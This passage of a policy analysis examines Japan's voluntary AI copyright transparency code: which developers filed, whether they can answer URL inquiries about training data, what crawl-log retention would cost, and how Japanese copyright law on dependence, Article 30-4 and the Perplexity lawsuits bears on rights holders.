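ABEJA had been one of the code's most prominent critics. In a summary it presented in April, which the Cabinet Office published, ABEJA objected that the EU's AI Act contains nothing equivalent to Principles 2 and 3, and that the code was inconsistent with the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for disclosure by AI companies. ABEJA filed on the first day and declined both principles, so it got onto the official list without agreeing to answer the inquiries it had opposed. The ten other start-ups behind the summary, including Stockmark, Algomatic and Laboro.AI, were not on the list of 27 October.

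### SB Intuitions' qualified promise

SB Intuitions accepted the code for its Sarashina3 series and other models, and promised to answer URL inquiries from both rights holders and users.

SB Intuitions has promised to answer inquiries only as far as it considers reasonable, and it will take into account which records it has kept and how it manages them. Its published policy gives a rough guide to the scope and timing of its answers, and it takes inquiries through an online form. Commenters in the consultation had asked the government for a standard form and a deadline, but the code contains neither, so SB Intuitions has done more than the code requires in this respect.

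The word "reasonable" still leaves SB Intuitions a lot of freedom. It could answer inquiries about websites that nobody is likely to sue over and decline the awkward ones, and each inquirer would see only their own reply. With the policy, an inquirer can at least compare a refusal with what the company said it would do. SB Intuitions should also say whether a "no" means that it did not use a site or only that it found no record of the site, since the two differ if its records are incomplete.

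A photographer who is preparing a lawsuit and wants to know whether the three companies collected data from her website can expect very different responses. SB Intuitions should consider her inquiry and may give her a yes or no. ABEJA has said she should search its public datasets herself. Google has already said it will not answer, though she can use Google-Extended to refuse future training. If she needs Google's answer for her case, she will have to try the courts.

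### How the disclosures compare with the government's samples

The secretariat's sample answers are the only official guide to how much detail a company should give. The English version, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, has 17 items. Many concern the model itself or the company's internal arrangements. For example, in one sample the model learned to predict the next word from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and in another the chief AI officer is responsible for a team's work.

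Only two of the 17 items, the entries on crawlers and training data, are likely to give an author a clue about whether her work was used. In the sample, the training data entry has blanks for the names of a public dataset and a data provider. The code itself asks only for "matters related to" public datasets, which a company could satisfy with much less detail. If companies follow the sample and name the dataset, an author may be able to search it, as ABEJA suggests.

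The sample answer on pirate sites is weaker because it does not mention data the company already has. A company could give it truthfully even if its existing models were trained on pirated manga. In the sample, the company reviews a site when a public body or similar source reports it, and then takes measures such as excluding it. It also exchanges information with rights holders' organisations. This is a sensible routine for future crawling, and it would give CODA somewhere to send its findings.

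In the sample answer, the company keeps its training logs "for the duration of use". This is more specific than the code's "certain period of time" and partly meets the record industry's request for a stated period. The sample answer does not specify whether the logs should include web addresses, so a company could keep its logs for years and still be unable to answer a URL inquiry.

Foreign companies should be careful with the English samples, which seem to come from an earlier draft. Their introduction still refers to the public comment period, which ended in January. The Japanese samples that the Cabinet Office gave the panel on 18 August explicitly list material for retrieval-augmented generation as a type of data, but the English samples do not. The English text of the code mentions this material, so a company that reads both documents should notice the difference, but one that just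 copies the samples' layout might leave out the data newspapers worry about most.

SB Intuitions' crawler page is a real disclosure that can be used for comparison. The page predates the company's October filing by six months, so the filing may include some of the information missing from the page.

| Item | Government's sample answer | SB Intuitions' crawler page |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A name for each crawler | SBIntuitionsBot and SBIntuitions-SearchBot |
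| Purpose | Collecting data to improve the model | AI development and analysis for one; looking up pages to answer users' questions for the other |
| Collection period | A starting date for each crawler | Not given |
| Third-party crawlers | Names and starting dates | Not given |
| robots.txt | The company obeys it and links to its policy | The company obeys it and shows what to write in the file |
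| Paywalls | The company respects them | Not mentioned |
| Pirate sites | The company excludes reported sites | Not mentioned |
| Contact | A contact point for copyright | A general contact page |

The page is more helpful than the sample on the crawlers' purposes and robots.txt. SB Intuitions explains that SBIntuitions-SearchBot visits websites when someone asks its Sarashina service a question, and that the company does not use what this crawler finds for AI development. Because the crawler that collects training data has a separate name, a newspaper can block it and still let the search crawler link to its articles, or block both. The newspaper association wanted this kind of separation from companies that run AI search. SB Intuitions also warns that its crawlers take some time to respond to changes in robots.txt.

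The page explains how a novelist who publishes short stories on her own website can keep SBIntuitionsBot away from them. If she has kept her server logs, she can also search for the crawler's name and see which stories it requested and when. She would learn more about her own work this way than from a URL inquiry, which covers only the website as a whole, but a visit does not prove that the company trained a model on the story.

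SB Intuitions' page gives no starting date, so a writer checking her server logs for the company's crawler cannot tell how far back to look. Even if she finds no visits, the company may have obtained her stories from someone else's crawler or dataset, and the page lists none. A novelist who publishes on a large platform usually can't see its server logs or edit its robots.txt file, so the page is of little use to her, and she would have to send an inquiry instead.

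SB Intuitions had already published its crawlers' names and robots.txt instructions before the government adopted the code, so the code seems to have added mainly the company's promise to answer inquiries. Companies missing from the list may likewise have published such information on their own pages.

### Companies missing from the list

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were not on the list of 27 October, although all five offer AI models or services in Japan. The Japanese developers NTT, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI were not on it either.

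Rights holders will probably notice two absences in particular: OpenAI, to which CODA wrote about Sora 2, and Perplexity, which three newspapers have sued.

Companies missing from the list have not necessarily refused. The code sets no deadline for filing, and the secretariat warned that it may need time to add a company after receiving its notice. More companies may have joined since 27 October. But companies had two months between the code's adoption and the opening of filing, and they had known the main requests since the December draft. Google published a disclosure for its whole range of services on the first day, so size and complexity alone do not explain why the other large developers had not.

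According to the minutes of the expert panel's November 2025 meeting, one member worried that only domestic companies would come under pressure to comply, while the biggest platforms would ignore the guideline or appear to follow it by offering explanations. Google's filing partly fits this prediction, since it published an overview but gave an explanation instead of agreeing to answer inquiries. However, ABEJA, a Japanese start-up, also gave an explanation instead of agreeing to answer them. With positions known for only three companies, it is too early to say that foreign companies are behaving worse than Japanese ones.

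The small number of filers is also not very surprising. A participant at that meeting also said that very few companies develop foundation models, and that hardly any Japanese firms offer the kind covered by EU law. But the code also covers providers, which are far more numerous and would eventually make up most of the list if the code were working as written.

### Inquiries and reactions so far

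No rights holder or user appears to have publicly reported making a URL inquiry since filing opened. SB Intuitions' form makes it easy to submit one, but rights holders preparing a case have good reasons to keep their evidence private.

The inquirer's pledge may also keep later inquiries out of public view. A manga artist who gives a planned lawsuit as her purpose might break her pledge by posting the company's reply on social media. The code calls for companies to keep records of how they respond to rights holders, but it doesn't call for them to publish those records. Companies could solve this by reporting in their yearly update how many inquiries they received, how many they answered, and how long the answers took. That would reveal no trade secrets, and it would show whether SB Intuitions interprets "reasonable" generously or strictly.

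The rights holders' associations that addressed the panel do not appear to have published any reaction to the filings either. Their silence does not imply approval, since the newspaper association and CODA had both wanted inquiries to cover more than web addresses, and Google and ABEJA have declined even inquiries about web addresses.

On 23 October, three days before filing opened, the digital minister said the government would check the state of the filings, follow up, and update the code as needed, according to 春夏冬. Officials will have to read the disclosures and compare the answers to do this, because Google and SB Intuitions would each count as one in a tally of filings.

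## Can a developer say whether a given web page was in its training data?

A developer that stored each page's address along with its text can answer a URL inquiry by searching its own files. If it discarded the addresses, it may be unable to recover them. In either case, it can't get the answer from the finished model. Google and ABEJA both cited technical obstacles when they declined inquiries in October, but Google's argument was based on how models work, and ABEJA's on its own records.

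### How a page gets from a website into a model

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a flood, and a developer that wants news articles for training gives its crawler the address of the newspaper's front page. The crawler downloads the front page, follows its links to other pages, and keeps following links until it reaches the flood article and downloads it. Nobody at the developer has to enter the article's address or even know that the article exists.

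The crawler needs a page's address to request the page, though. It also has to keep a list of the pages it has visited, or it would keep returning to pages that link to each other. When the crawl ends, the developer can save this list or delete it. Web archives normally save it, and their standard file format, WARC, stores each page with its address and time of download.

The developer then prepares the pages for training. One program extracts the article's text and drops the menus and advertisements. Filters delete pages that are in the wrong language, very short or otherwise unsuitable. Another program looks for duplicates and keeps one copy of each text. The order of these steps varies, but each program can save the page's address with the text or save only the text. Keeping the address takes one extra field per page. If one program drops it, later programs cannot restore it.

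Removing duplicates can delete a page's address from the data while leaving its text there. If the flood article came from the news agency Kyodo, several regional newspapers may have published the same words. A developer that keeps one copy might keep the one on a web portal and delete the rest. The data would then contain the article, but not the address of any regional newspaper's copy.

For training, software splits the text into tokens, joins many texts into long sequences and shuffles them. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. These steps usually don't use the pages' web addresses. The developer still has the prepared text in separate files, which it can keep or delete.

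### What the model stores and what the developer stores

BSA told the expert panel on 21 April, four months before adoption, that developers convert billions of pieces of data into numbers and that training leaves only parameters describing statistical patterns. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, BSA concluded that nobody can trace an output to a single web address, because the model does not store the original data. JEITA made the same argument two days later, saying that training compresses and merges what the system learns, so the connection between an output and its source is generally lost.

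This is mostly right about models. They memorise some passages word for word, especially those that occur many times in the data, but they don't reliably store where those passages were published. The panel member Tamura pointed out that nobody can say which of many Doraemon pictures led to a particular lookalike.

In a URL inquiry, the person asking supplies the address, and the company checks whether that address is among its crawling targets or data sources. The company could do this without running the model or tracing an output.

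BSA had written that answering was technically infeasible, but only that models do "not necessarily" store training data, so Jun Okada, another panel member, asked whether it was really impossible or whether some companies could do it in some cases. BSA apologised for the confusing wording and repeated that the models do not store the data. It did not say what records its members keep of their crawling, which Okada needed to know.

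A page can be in the training data and still have almost no effect on the model, so BSA's point that any one page has little effect on the output does not answer the question either.

According to the Cabinet Office minutes of 23 April, JEITA told the panel that companies do not keep the links they trained on in a database. It said that even if an output closely resembled the work at the address in an inquiry, companies would find it hard to confirm that they had used that address. This is a fair reason for being unable to answer about existing models, but it describes current practice and does not show that a company would be unable to keep such a database for its next model.

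A commenter in the consultation more practically suggested letting companies answer "unknown" if they have no logs or if checking would be very expensive. An artist would learn more from that answer than from an explanation of parameters, because she would know that the company's records are missing and she should look for evidence elsewhere.

### What ABEJA said it could answer

Furukawa, ABEJA's lawyer, gave the panel the most detailed account of crawling on 23 April. To collect a newspaper's articles, a company enters the address of the front page, and the crawler finds and downloads the articles. The company therefore has a list of front pages but no list of the pages it downloaded. Furukawa said someone could find the downloads by going through the crawler's logs, but that ordinary crawlers, as far as Furukawa knew, do not automatically record which address each download came from.

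That is too broad a claim about crawlers, since some widely used ones do write such a log and others can save pages in the WARC format. It is quite believable of a small company's own program, which may save only the text the company wants.

Jun Okada asked whether a company could at least say that a site was on its list of starting addresses. He would accept caveats, such as that the company does not know which pages the crawler downloaded or whether their content has changed since. Furukawa agreed that this was technically possible, but stressed that the answer covered only the technology and that the objection about trade secrets remained.

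Tamura then suggested other rough answers that a company might be able to give:

- It collects from the web in general, so the site is probably included.
- It collects only from certain kinds of sites.
- It stopped collecting on a certain date, so later work cannot be in the data.

Furukawa said that, trade secrets aside, companies sometimes have such information and could use it to answer. The remaining difficulties were the number of inquiries and the judgements a company would have to make about each one, including whether the person needed the answer. In some cases, Furukawa said, the similarity between two works would be enough proof without any training data. These difficulties are not technical, but they are a burden for a start-up with no legal staff.

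Furukawa's concession is more important than it may have seemed in April, because the code's typical inquiry is only about the domain, and a starting list is enough to answer it. A company with a list of front pages can look up the domain in seconds. A "yes" from the list is reliable, though only about the domain, but a "no" is less reliable if the company let its crawler follow links to other websites, because the crawler could have downloaded pages from sites not on the list.

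ABEJA's refusal in October therefore needs more explanation. The company said it did not hold the addresses that crawlers had visited, but a list of starting addresses would be enough to answer a typical inquiry. Perhaps other organisations did the crawling for its datasets and ABEJA never had such a list. If so, saying so would make its refusal much more convincing.

The Cabinet Office draft of 18 August is not entirely consistent about what a company should check. The main text of Principle 2 refers to whether the training data include the address, while the typical case refers to whether the crawler targeted the domain. If a company crawled a newspaper's site and then deleted everything from it, the correct answer would be "no" under the main text and "yes" under the typical case. Companies should say which question they are answering.

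### JEITA's refusal and the record industry's claim

Tamura put the same question to JEITA, which said it was hard to name any level of detail that companies could manage, because generative AI does not save or search for web addresses and connecting outputs to addresses would be a heavy burden. JEITA added that even if the panel found a workable level, companies would have to pay for web pages about each model and for staff to handle inquiries. Tamura had thought that JEITA minded Principle 2 less than Principle 3, but JEITA said it could accept neither.

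JEITA's answer is weaker than ABEJA's because JEITA again treats an inquiry as a request to trace an output. JEITA does not explain why a company that ran its own crawler could not say which sites it had crawled. It would have a stronger argument about members that build on someone else's model, since they did no crawling and have no list to check. But the code already lets those members name the model's developer instead.

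IFPI said in its written opinion for the April hearing that companies could give rights holders full records of their training data, given what AI companies abroad already do. It wanted the government to delete the words limiting inquiries to information a company can "easily access and verify".

If large companies keep such records, it can be done. But the record industry gives only one example, an unnamed technology company that may have received its recordings under contract. That example doesn't show that anyone has kept the address of every page in a crawl of the open web.

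Deleting the limit would not restore missing records either, but it would remove an incentive not to keep records. Under the code, a company that keeps good records has more to search and disclose than one that deletes its web addresses, which can truthfully say it has nothing to consult. The code's request that companies keep training logs weakens this incentive only slightly, because it does not mention web addresses.

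### What records would answer a question about one article

Furukawa told the panel that a company might delete half of what it downloads. Many of the pages a crawler collects from a newspaper's site are not articles, and the company has to remove them. Furukawa argued that a list of downloads would therefore be misleading. The company would also need to record which pages it had deleted, and no system for this existed. Building one would be expensive, and the system might be too slow to use.

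Suppose the crawler brings back 1,000 pages from the newspaper's site and the developer deletes 500. The newspaper then asks about its flood article. How much the developer can tell it depends on the records:

| What the developer kept | What it can say about the flood article |
|---|---|
| The list of starting addresses | The newspaper's site was a target |
| The addresses of all 1,000 downloads | The crawler downloaded the article |
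| The address of each of the 500 texts that survived | The article is in the data prepared for training |
| The date of each download as well | Roughly which version of the article it is |
| The addresses of duplicates it removed | The same text is in the data from another site |
| A list of the data used for each model | Which models trained on the article |

If only the list of 1,000 downloads is available, a page chosen at random from it has a one in two chance of having survived. The chance is probably higher for the flood article, since the developer mainly wanted to remove pages that were not articles. The newspaper would learn a good deal even from this incomplete record.

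The developer can do better without the complicated system Furukawa described. If it keeps each address attached to its text, it does not have to record deletions. After preparation, the 500 remaining texts still have their addresses, and any other address on the site is not in the data. The developer could copy these addresses into a separate list and search it when an inquiry arrives.

Duplicates are the exception. If the developer removed the newspaper's copy of the flood article and kept the portal's, a search for the newspaper's web address would find nothing. The developer could correctly say that the address was not in the data, but this would give the newspaper the false impression that its article was not there either. To avoid this, the developer would have to record the addresses of the copies it removed alongside the copy it kept.

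Pages also change, so the start-ups thought a company would have to store the content as well. Storing the download date solves much of this problem. If the crawler visited in March and the newspaper corrected the article in April, the newspaper can look up the March version in its own archive. The developer could also store a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes when the text changes. A fingerprint is less convenient for outsiders because it matches only if both sides extract the text from the page in exactly the same way.

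None of this helps with data that a company has already collected without recording the addresses. Ueno, a panel member, asked whether companies could reconstruct the history of earlier crawls, and Furukawa said they could not. A developer without those logs can only answer "unknown". An inquiry about a model from 2024 may therefore fail even if the developer keeps perfect records from now on.

### How large the log would be

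Ueno also asked whether recording every address would produce a lot of data and slow the crawler. Furukawa said the storage would be expensive, but gave the panel no estimate for the addresses alone.

As a rough illustration, suppose each line of the log takes up 150 bytes: 100 for the address, 32 for a fingerprint, and the rest for the date and a note of what happened to the page. A log of ten billion pages would take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. If the text of an average page takes up 5,000 bytes, the text of all those pages would take up 50 terabytes, more than 30 times as much.

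The start-ups' figure for cloud storage works out to roughly 10,000 yen per terabyte a month, so storing the log would cost about 15,000 yen a month. If the company crawled the same number of pages every month for a year and kept every log, it would have 18 terabytes of logs and a monthly bill of about 180,000 yen. Compression would reduce the bill, because addresses on the same site begin with the same characters, but an index to make the logs quick to search would increase it.

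The real figures could easily be two or three times higher. Even then, the start-ups' objection about storage applies much more strongly to keeping every page than to keeping a list of addresses. Writing 150 bytes for each page should not slow a crawler much, since downloading the page involves far more data. Staff time would probably cost more than storage, because someone has to adapt the programs that prepare the data and check that none of them drops the address. A start-up that trains a small, specialised model on a few million pages could fit its log on a memory stick.

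### What people can search today

Public datasets show that developers can keep web addresses with the text through every step before training. C4, which Google researchers built in 2019 from a public crawl of the web, stores an address and a time with each text. FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, does the same for trillions of tokens. The makers of both datasets filtered the pages and removed duplicates. These datasets are better evidence than IFPI's unnamed company that record-keeping is feasible, but they do not show what any company did with the data it keeps private.

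Both datasets are built from data collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes billions of web pages. Its index is public, so an author can enter the address of a page or a whole site and see when Common Crawl downloaded it. She can usually retrieve the saved version too, even if the page has since changed.

If an author finds her page in a public crawl, she knows that any developer could have trained on it, but not whether a particular one did. The developer may have used a different month's crawl, or its filters may have removed the page. If she doesn't find it, a developer with its own crawler may still have collected it.

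Searching by text does not require a page's address. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo language models for long passages that match a model's answer word for word. It covers trillions of tokens within seconds and shows the user the matching documents. The tool works because the institute publishes its training data and has indexed it.

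OLMoTrace finds a copied passage wherever it was published, including on a site that reposted it without permission, but it will not find a translation or a close paraphrase. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the model's answer, since the model may have learned the same words from several places or produced a common phrase by chance. BSA is therefore right that tracing an output to one source is difficult even when the data are completely open.

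Outsiders cannot use a tool like this on Google's or OpenAI's models because the training data are not public, but the companies could build their own. If a developer still has the text it trained on, it could search for a sentence from the flood article even if it lost the article's address years ago. This would come close to meeting the newspaper association's request that inquiries cover particular content, but the code does not call for it. Indexing trillions of tokens would also cost a start-up far more than keeping a list of addresses.

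Pictures are harder for both sides to trace. An image file usually has its own address, often on a different domain from the page that displays it. An illustrator who gives a company only her gallery page's address could get a "no" if the company's records contain only the image file's address. Including both addresses in her inquiry would help avoid this. Some public image datasets, such as those of the nonprofit LAION, consist of image addresses and captions, so anyone with a copy can search it for a domain.

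CODA wanted companies to treat an official web address as identifying a work and then check all their data for that work. A company would need software that compares images by appearance, because a list of addresses can't show whether the work is anywhere in the data. For anime, it would have to compare frames from a very large number of videos. It would also have to decide how similar a fan's drawing must be to count as the studio's character.

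## Would an answer help a rights holder under Japanese copyright law?

An answer to a URL inquiry helps most when an AI image is similar enough to an obscure work to infringe it, but the similarity could still be a coincidence. It adds little when the image is almost identical to the work, because copying is then the only likely explanation. If the rights holder objects to the training itself, an answer can help show that the company copied the work, but Article 30-4 may still permit that copying.

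### Similarity and dependence

AI output infringes copyright only if it meets the two tests CODA described, similarity and dependence. Japanese courts apply the same tests to copying by people. Output is similar if it lets people directly perceive the essential creative features of the older work. A shared style or idea is not enough, so an illustrator known for watercolour foxes cannot stop others from generating watercolour foxes.

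Dependence means that the newer work drew on the older one, so two photographers who independently take almost the same picture of Mount Fuji do not infringe each other's copyright. When the defendant is a person, courts look for signs that they knew the older work, such as a chance to see it or a resemblance too close for coincidence. But the panel member Tamura explained in his slides *AIと著作権* (2024) that the defendant need not have noticed the work. For example, someone who scans a whole book without looking at the pages has still copied its illustrations.

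Generative AI complicates this test because the user may never have come across the older work, and nobody can trace exactly how the model produced its output. Yasuyuki Aichi writes in *AIによるコンテンツ生成と依拠性* that legal scholars disagree about whether dependence should mean the same thing for AI as for people.

In its 2024 guidance on AI and copyright, the Agency for Cultural Affairs distinguishes three situations:

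- **The user knew the work.** The output depends on it, for example because the user uploaded the picture or typed its title.
- **The user did not know the work, but the model had trained on it.** A court would normally presume dependence. The user may be able to rebut this by showing that the system cannot output the work's creative expression, for instance because of a filter.
- **The user did not know the work, and the model had not trained on it.** The resemblance is a coincidence, and there is no infringement.

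If the user did not know the work, the outcome depends on whether the work was in the training data. The rights holder does not always need direct evidence that it was, because a court can presume dependence if the output's high similarity to her work alone supports it. The defendant then has to produce evidence against that presumption, such as proof that the work was not in the data.

The guidance does not bind the courts, and the decisions it cites on dependence date from 1978 to 1999. The agency followed the guidance in July 2024 with practical advice for developers, users and rights holders, *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス*. The agency does not appear to have revised the guidance since, and JEITA still relied on it in April 2026.

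### Is the presumption enough?

According to the Cabinet Office minutes of the hearing on 23 April, four months before the government adopted the code, JEITA argued that URL inquiries are unnecessary because a rights holder with a highly similar image can already get a court to presume dependence. JEITA said a company that wants to deny dependence will then have to produce some data of its own accord.

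The book publishers told the panel that dependence is especially hard to prove when AI is involved. They wanted courts to presume infringement in more cases and said answers under Principles 2 and 3 would help establish it.

JEITA is right about near copies, but its argument assumes a high degree of similarity. An image can share enough creative detail with a drawing to infringe copyright, but not enough to rule out coincidence. The artist then needs other evidence that the model had access to her drawing. CODA's concern about little-known works is also most convincing in these cases, since the guidance lets even an unknown artist rely on the presumption if the resemblance is close enough.

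Tamura took a position between the two sides. He told JEITA and ABEJA that similarity leads courts to presume dependence, but that some evidence of access makes the presumption much stronger. He therefore thought Principle 2 could be useful, and that the panel could adjust how much detail it required. JEITA accepted that a "yes" might strengthen the presumption but doubted that this justified the burden on companies.

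Tamura did not address what happens when the answer is "no". A company that never collected from a site has good reason to say so, because this supports the argument that the resemblance is a coincidence. Companies may therefore be more willing to give answers that help their defence than answers that help the artist. However, a "no" about one web address does not rule out the possibility that the company collected a copy reposted elsewhere.

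Tamura thought Principle 3 was hardly needed. A user who wants to deny dependence has to show that the work came about independently, and an answer about one web address does not establish that. ABEJA's lawyer, Furukawa, doubted that anyone would use the principle, because a sensible user who notices a strong resemblance will not publish the image. A commenter in the consultation had said the same.

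This is persuasive for users who have not yet published anything. Ueno, another panel member, raised the case of a user who publishes an image and then receives a warning from a copyright owner. Furukawa had suggested that Principle 2 would cover this, but Ueno pointed out that Principle 2 is for people enforcing their own rights, not for those accused of infringement. Furukawa agreed, and said the user could instead ask a court to declare that there was no infringement and use the existing procedures for obtaining evidence. That is a heavy burden for a user who only wants to know whether to take the image down. An answer under Principle 3 would be cheaper than going to court, although a "no" would not prove that the user was safe.

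### Other ways to obtain evidence

Furukawa also objected to Principle 2 because Japanese law already has procedures for obtaining evidence. People in many kinds of dispute need information that the other side holds. Furukawa asked why copyright owners should get special help against AI companies when even people with claims involving life or physical injury do not.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because a patient in Japan who suspects malpractice can ask the hospital for her own medical records before deciding whether to sue, while an artist has no similar right to see what an AI company holds. The complaint about special treatment is also weaker because the code is not binding.

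Commenters in the consultation named two procedures a rights holder can use before suing. In the first, she notifies the other side in writing that she intends to sue, and can then send it questions clearly necessary for preparing her case. In the second, her lawyer asks the local bar association to request information from a company or public body. The bar association first decides whether the request is appropriate.

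Both procedures are broader than a URL inquiry in that the questions can concern a particular drawing as well as a web address. But neither carries a penalty for refusing to answer, and the other side need not answer pre-suit questions about trade secrets. A determined company can therefore avoid them almost as easily as it can avoid the code. The code's main advantages are that the artist can ask without a lawyer or a formal notice of a lawsuit, and that a company that accepts the code but refuses all inquiries must publicly explain why.

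Courts have stronger powers once a lawsuit begins. They can order a company to produce documents, and can examine them privately if the company says they contain secrets. If a party to the case disobeys, the court may accept the other side's account of what the documents contain. The 2024 guidance says both sides in an AI case may need these procedures. For example, a user accused of infringement might ask the court to obtain the developer's training data to show that the work was not in it.

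Furukawa preferred these procedures because judges and bar associations have the expertise to decide who owns a work and whether the information is necessary. They are better at this than a start-up without a lawyer. But a court order comes too late to help someone decide whether to sue. The commercial broadcasters told the panel that knowing whether a company used their content is important at that stage, and asked that inquiries not overburden the person asking.

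Furukawa pointed out that rights holders around the world have sued AI companies without knowing what was in the training data. So disclosure is not always necessary for a lawsuit, but Furukawa's point leaves out the people the book publishers described, who gave up because suing costs too much.

### Is there any right to protect at the training stage?

Furukawa's broadest legal argument was that Article 30-4 places the use of works in training outside copyright, rather than excusing an infringement, so copyright owners have nothing to enforce at that stage. Furukawa therefore treated novels like camera readings and opposed special disclosure about them.

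The argument doesn't cover claims about output. Copyright still applies when a user generates and publishes a close copy of a drawing, and the training data are evidence of whether the copy was based on the drawing. So an artist can have a good reason to ask about training even if the training was lawful.

Whether Article 30-4 covers the training also depends on what the company did. Under the guidance, the article does not apply if a company deliberately trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in its training data. It also does not apply to a database for AI search if the company built it to reproduce such expression in answers.

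Another exception could be important for newspapers. Suppose a newspaper sells a database of its articles for computer analysis and blocks AI crawlers from its website. A company that gets around the block and collects large numbers of articles may be harming the market for that database. According to the guidance, this can take the copying outside Article 30-4, although some members of the committee that drafted it disagreed. The same could apply if the newspaper does not yet sell the database but its past business shows that it plans to.

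A "yes" to a URL inquiry would help the newspaper, because it would suggest that its block had failed. The newspaper would also need to know when the company collected the articles, since the crawler may have visited before the newspaper set up the block. The crawling periods that companies publish under Principle 1 could help establish the timing.

An illustrator is in a weaker position because simply objecting to training does not take her work outside Article 30-4, and she is unlikely to sell a database of her drawings for analysis. She would probably have to argue that the company trained its model in order to reproduce her creative expression.

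### An illustrator's case, with and without an answer

Suppose an illustrator has a small website with 40 drawings. One shows a fox in a patched raincoat, holding a cracked lantern. She finds a clothing shop selling T-shirts with a similar fox, and the owner says an AI image generator made the image. The owner has never heard of her and did not mention the drawing in the prompt.

She first has to find out which generator the shop used, because Principle 2 requires her to explain why she is asking a particular company. If the owner tells her, she can send the developer her website's address while she prepares a case against the shop. Her prospects depend on how close the two foxes are:

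| The shop's fox | No answer | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical, down to the patches and the crack | A court can presume dependence | The presumption is stronger | The shop can dispute dependence, but copies on other sites may explain the resemblance |
| Shares some creative details, but coincidence is plausible | She may fail to prove dependence | She has evidence that the model had access to her work | Her case is weaker than before |
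| Shares only the style and the idea of a fox in a raincoat | She loses | She loses | She loses |

The answer could decide the case in the middle row. A "yes" would cover the website as a whole, not individual drawings, but because the site has only 40 drawings, a court might readily accept that the developer collected the fox drawing. The rights holder may get no answer if the developer kept no record of the addresses.

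Winning against the shop might not bring her much money. A court can order the shop to stop selling the T-shirts without proof of intent or negligence, but damages require one or the other, which is hard to show for the period before the owner knew about her drawing. She might still recover the equivalent of a licence fee by arguing that the shop benefited unfairly from her work. If the shop keeps selling the T-shirts after she sends it the drawing, she will have a better claim for damages.

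She could also try to hold the developer responsible for the output. Under the guidance, the user is normally the infringer, but a developer is more likely to be liable if its system often produces infringing images, or if it knows that the system is likely to produce them and does nothing to prevent it. A "yes" about her website would not establish either condition, so she would do better to test the generator with ordinary prompts and record how often it produces her fox.

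A claim about the training would be harder still. Without an answer, she may be unable to show that the developer copied her drawing. A "yes" would help her prove copying, but the developer would then rely on Article 30-4. One similar fox is normally not enough to show that the developer meant to reproduce her creative expression. If the generator very often produced close copies of her work, a court could treat this as evidence of that intent, unless users' deliberate requests for copies caused it.

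She would have a stronger claim if someone had further trained a general model on her 40 drawings alone. The guidance recognises that a small set of one artist's works may share creative expression as well as a style. Training a model on them in order to reproduce that expression would fall outside Article 30-4. But she could not tell from a "yes" to a URL inquiry whether her website supplied all the training pictures or only 40 out of a billion. The developer's overview under Principle 1 might not show this either.

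Even if she proved that the training was unlawful, she probably could not have the model destroyed. Under the guidance, destruction is possible mainly when a model is highly likely to produce output similar to the work. She would have a better chance of making the developer remove her drawings from a dataset it is likely to reuse. If the developer trained its model abroad, she might also have to show that Japanese copyright law applies.

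### The newspapers' lawsuits against Perplexity

The best-known Japanese lawsuits against an AI company are mainly about AI search, so they do not directly test whether an answer about training data would help a rights holder. Yomiuri sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court in August 2025 for about 2.2 billion yen, alleging that it used about 120,000 articles without permission between February and June that year, according to SUCH TV's *Major Japanese newspaper sues AI firm Perplexity over 'free-riding' content use*. The complaint concerns articles that Perplexity collected and reproduced in its answers to users, according to aspenmayer's online summary, *Yomiuri Shimbun Sues AI Startup Perplexity for Copyright Infringement*.

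Asahi and Nikkei, which sued in the same court later that month, each asked for 2.2 billion yen. They accused Perplexity of copying and storing their articles, ignoring robots.txt and showing users inaccurate summaries under the newspapers' names, according to Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The law firm's summary does not list training a model among the complaints. All three newspapers also want the court to order Perplexity to stop the alleged conduct.

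Perplexity disputes Yomiuri's claims, according to OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). It also disputes Asahi's and Nikkei's, according to OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). Both reports date from May 2026, and the status of the cases since then is unknown.

These lawsuits partly support Furukawa's point that rights holders can sue without disclosure. But newspapers suing over AI search can gather evidence themselves. They can ask the service a question, save its answer and compare it with their articles, and they can check their server logs for visits from its crawlers. An artist who suspects that a company trained on her drawings two years ago may have no access to the relevant logs and no output that closely matches her work.

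The legal questions differ too. When a search service quotes an article that it has just retrieved, dependence is unlikely to be in much doubt. The court may instead have to decide whether the service copied articles to reproduce their expression, which would take the copying outside Article 30-4. Article 47-5 allows search services to show small parts of a work alongside their results, but Perplexity could rely on it only if its use of the articles was minor and incidental to the search.

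A ruling on these questions would matter to any newspaper worried about AI search, but it might not address how to prove that a model trained on a particular work. The complaint about robots.txt could have wider effects. If the court holds that ignoring the file makes a company more likely to be liable, newspapers will have a legal reason to ask which companies' crawlers visited their sites after being blocked.

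## Can a voluntary code move companies, foreign ones included?

Google filed on the first day, so at least one large foreign company has responded to the code, but it declined to answer URL inquiries. A voluntary code may be unable to get much more from a company of that size. Publishing an overview has little downside for Google, while answering inquiries could give someone evidence for a lawsuit.

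### Toothless or compulsory?

On 20 August, five days before the code's adoption, the Communist Party's newspaper Akahata called it "gutted" in the article *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026). It objected that the code had no legal force or penalties and strongly reflected companies' wishes. The complaint about companies' influence is only partly fair, because they won wide exemptions but failed to get Principles 2 and 3 removed. Some commenters in the January consultation had also wanted the code to be compulsory.

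Other commenters thought the draft code was nearly binding. One wrote that a public list of companies made it no different from binding regulation, and wanted an ordinary guideline without the comply-or-explain approach. BSA had the same worry in April, and JIPA expected companies to feel strong pressure to comply rather than explain, according to the Cabinet Office minutes.

The pressure on a company probably depends on its customers. A Japanese firm that sells chatbots to banks could lose a contract because it is not on the list. The risk is much smaller for an overseas company that sells an image generator to anonymous subscribers around the world.

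The list is also a weak form of pressure because it names only the companies that have filed. Readers can't tell whether a company missing from the list has refused, is exempt or is still preparing its disclosure. The government has dropped the passage on incentives that worried BSA. Companies showed little sign of feeling compelled to file, with only five filings on the first day.

### How publicity is supposed to work

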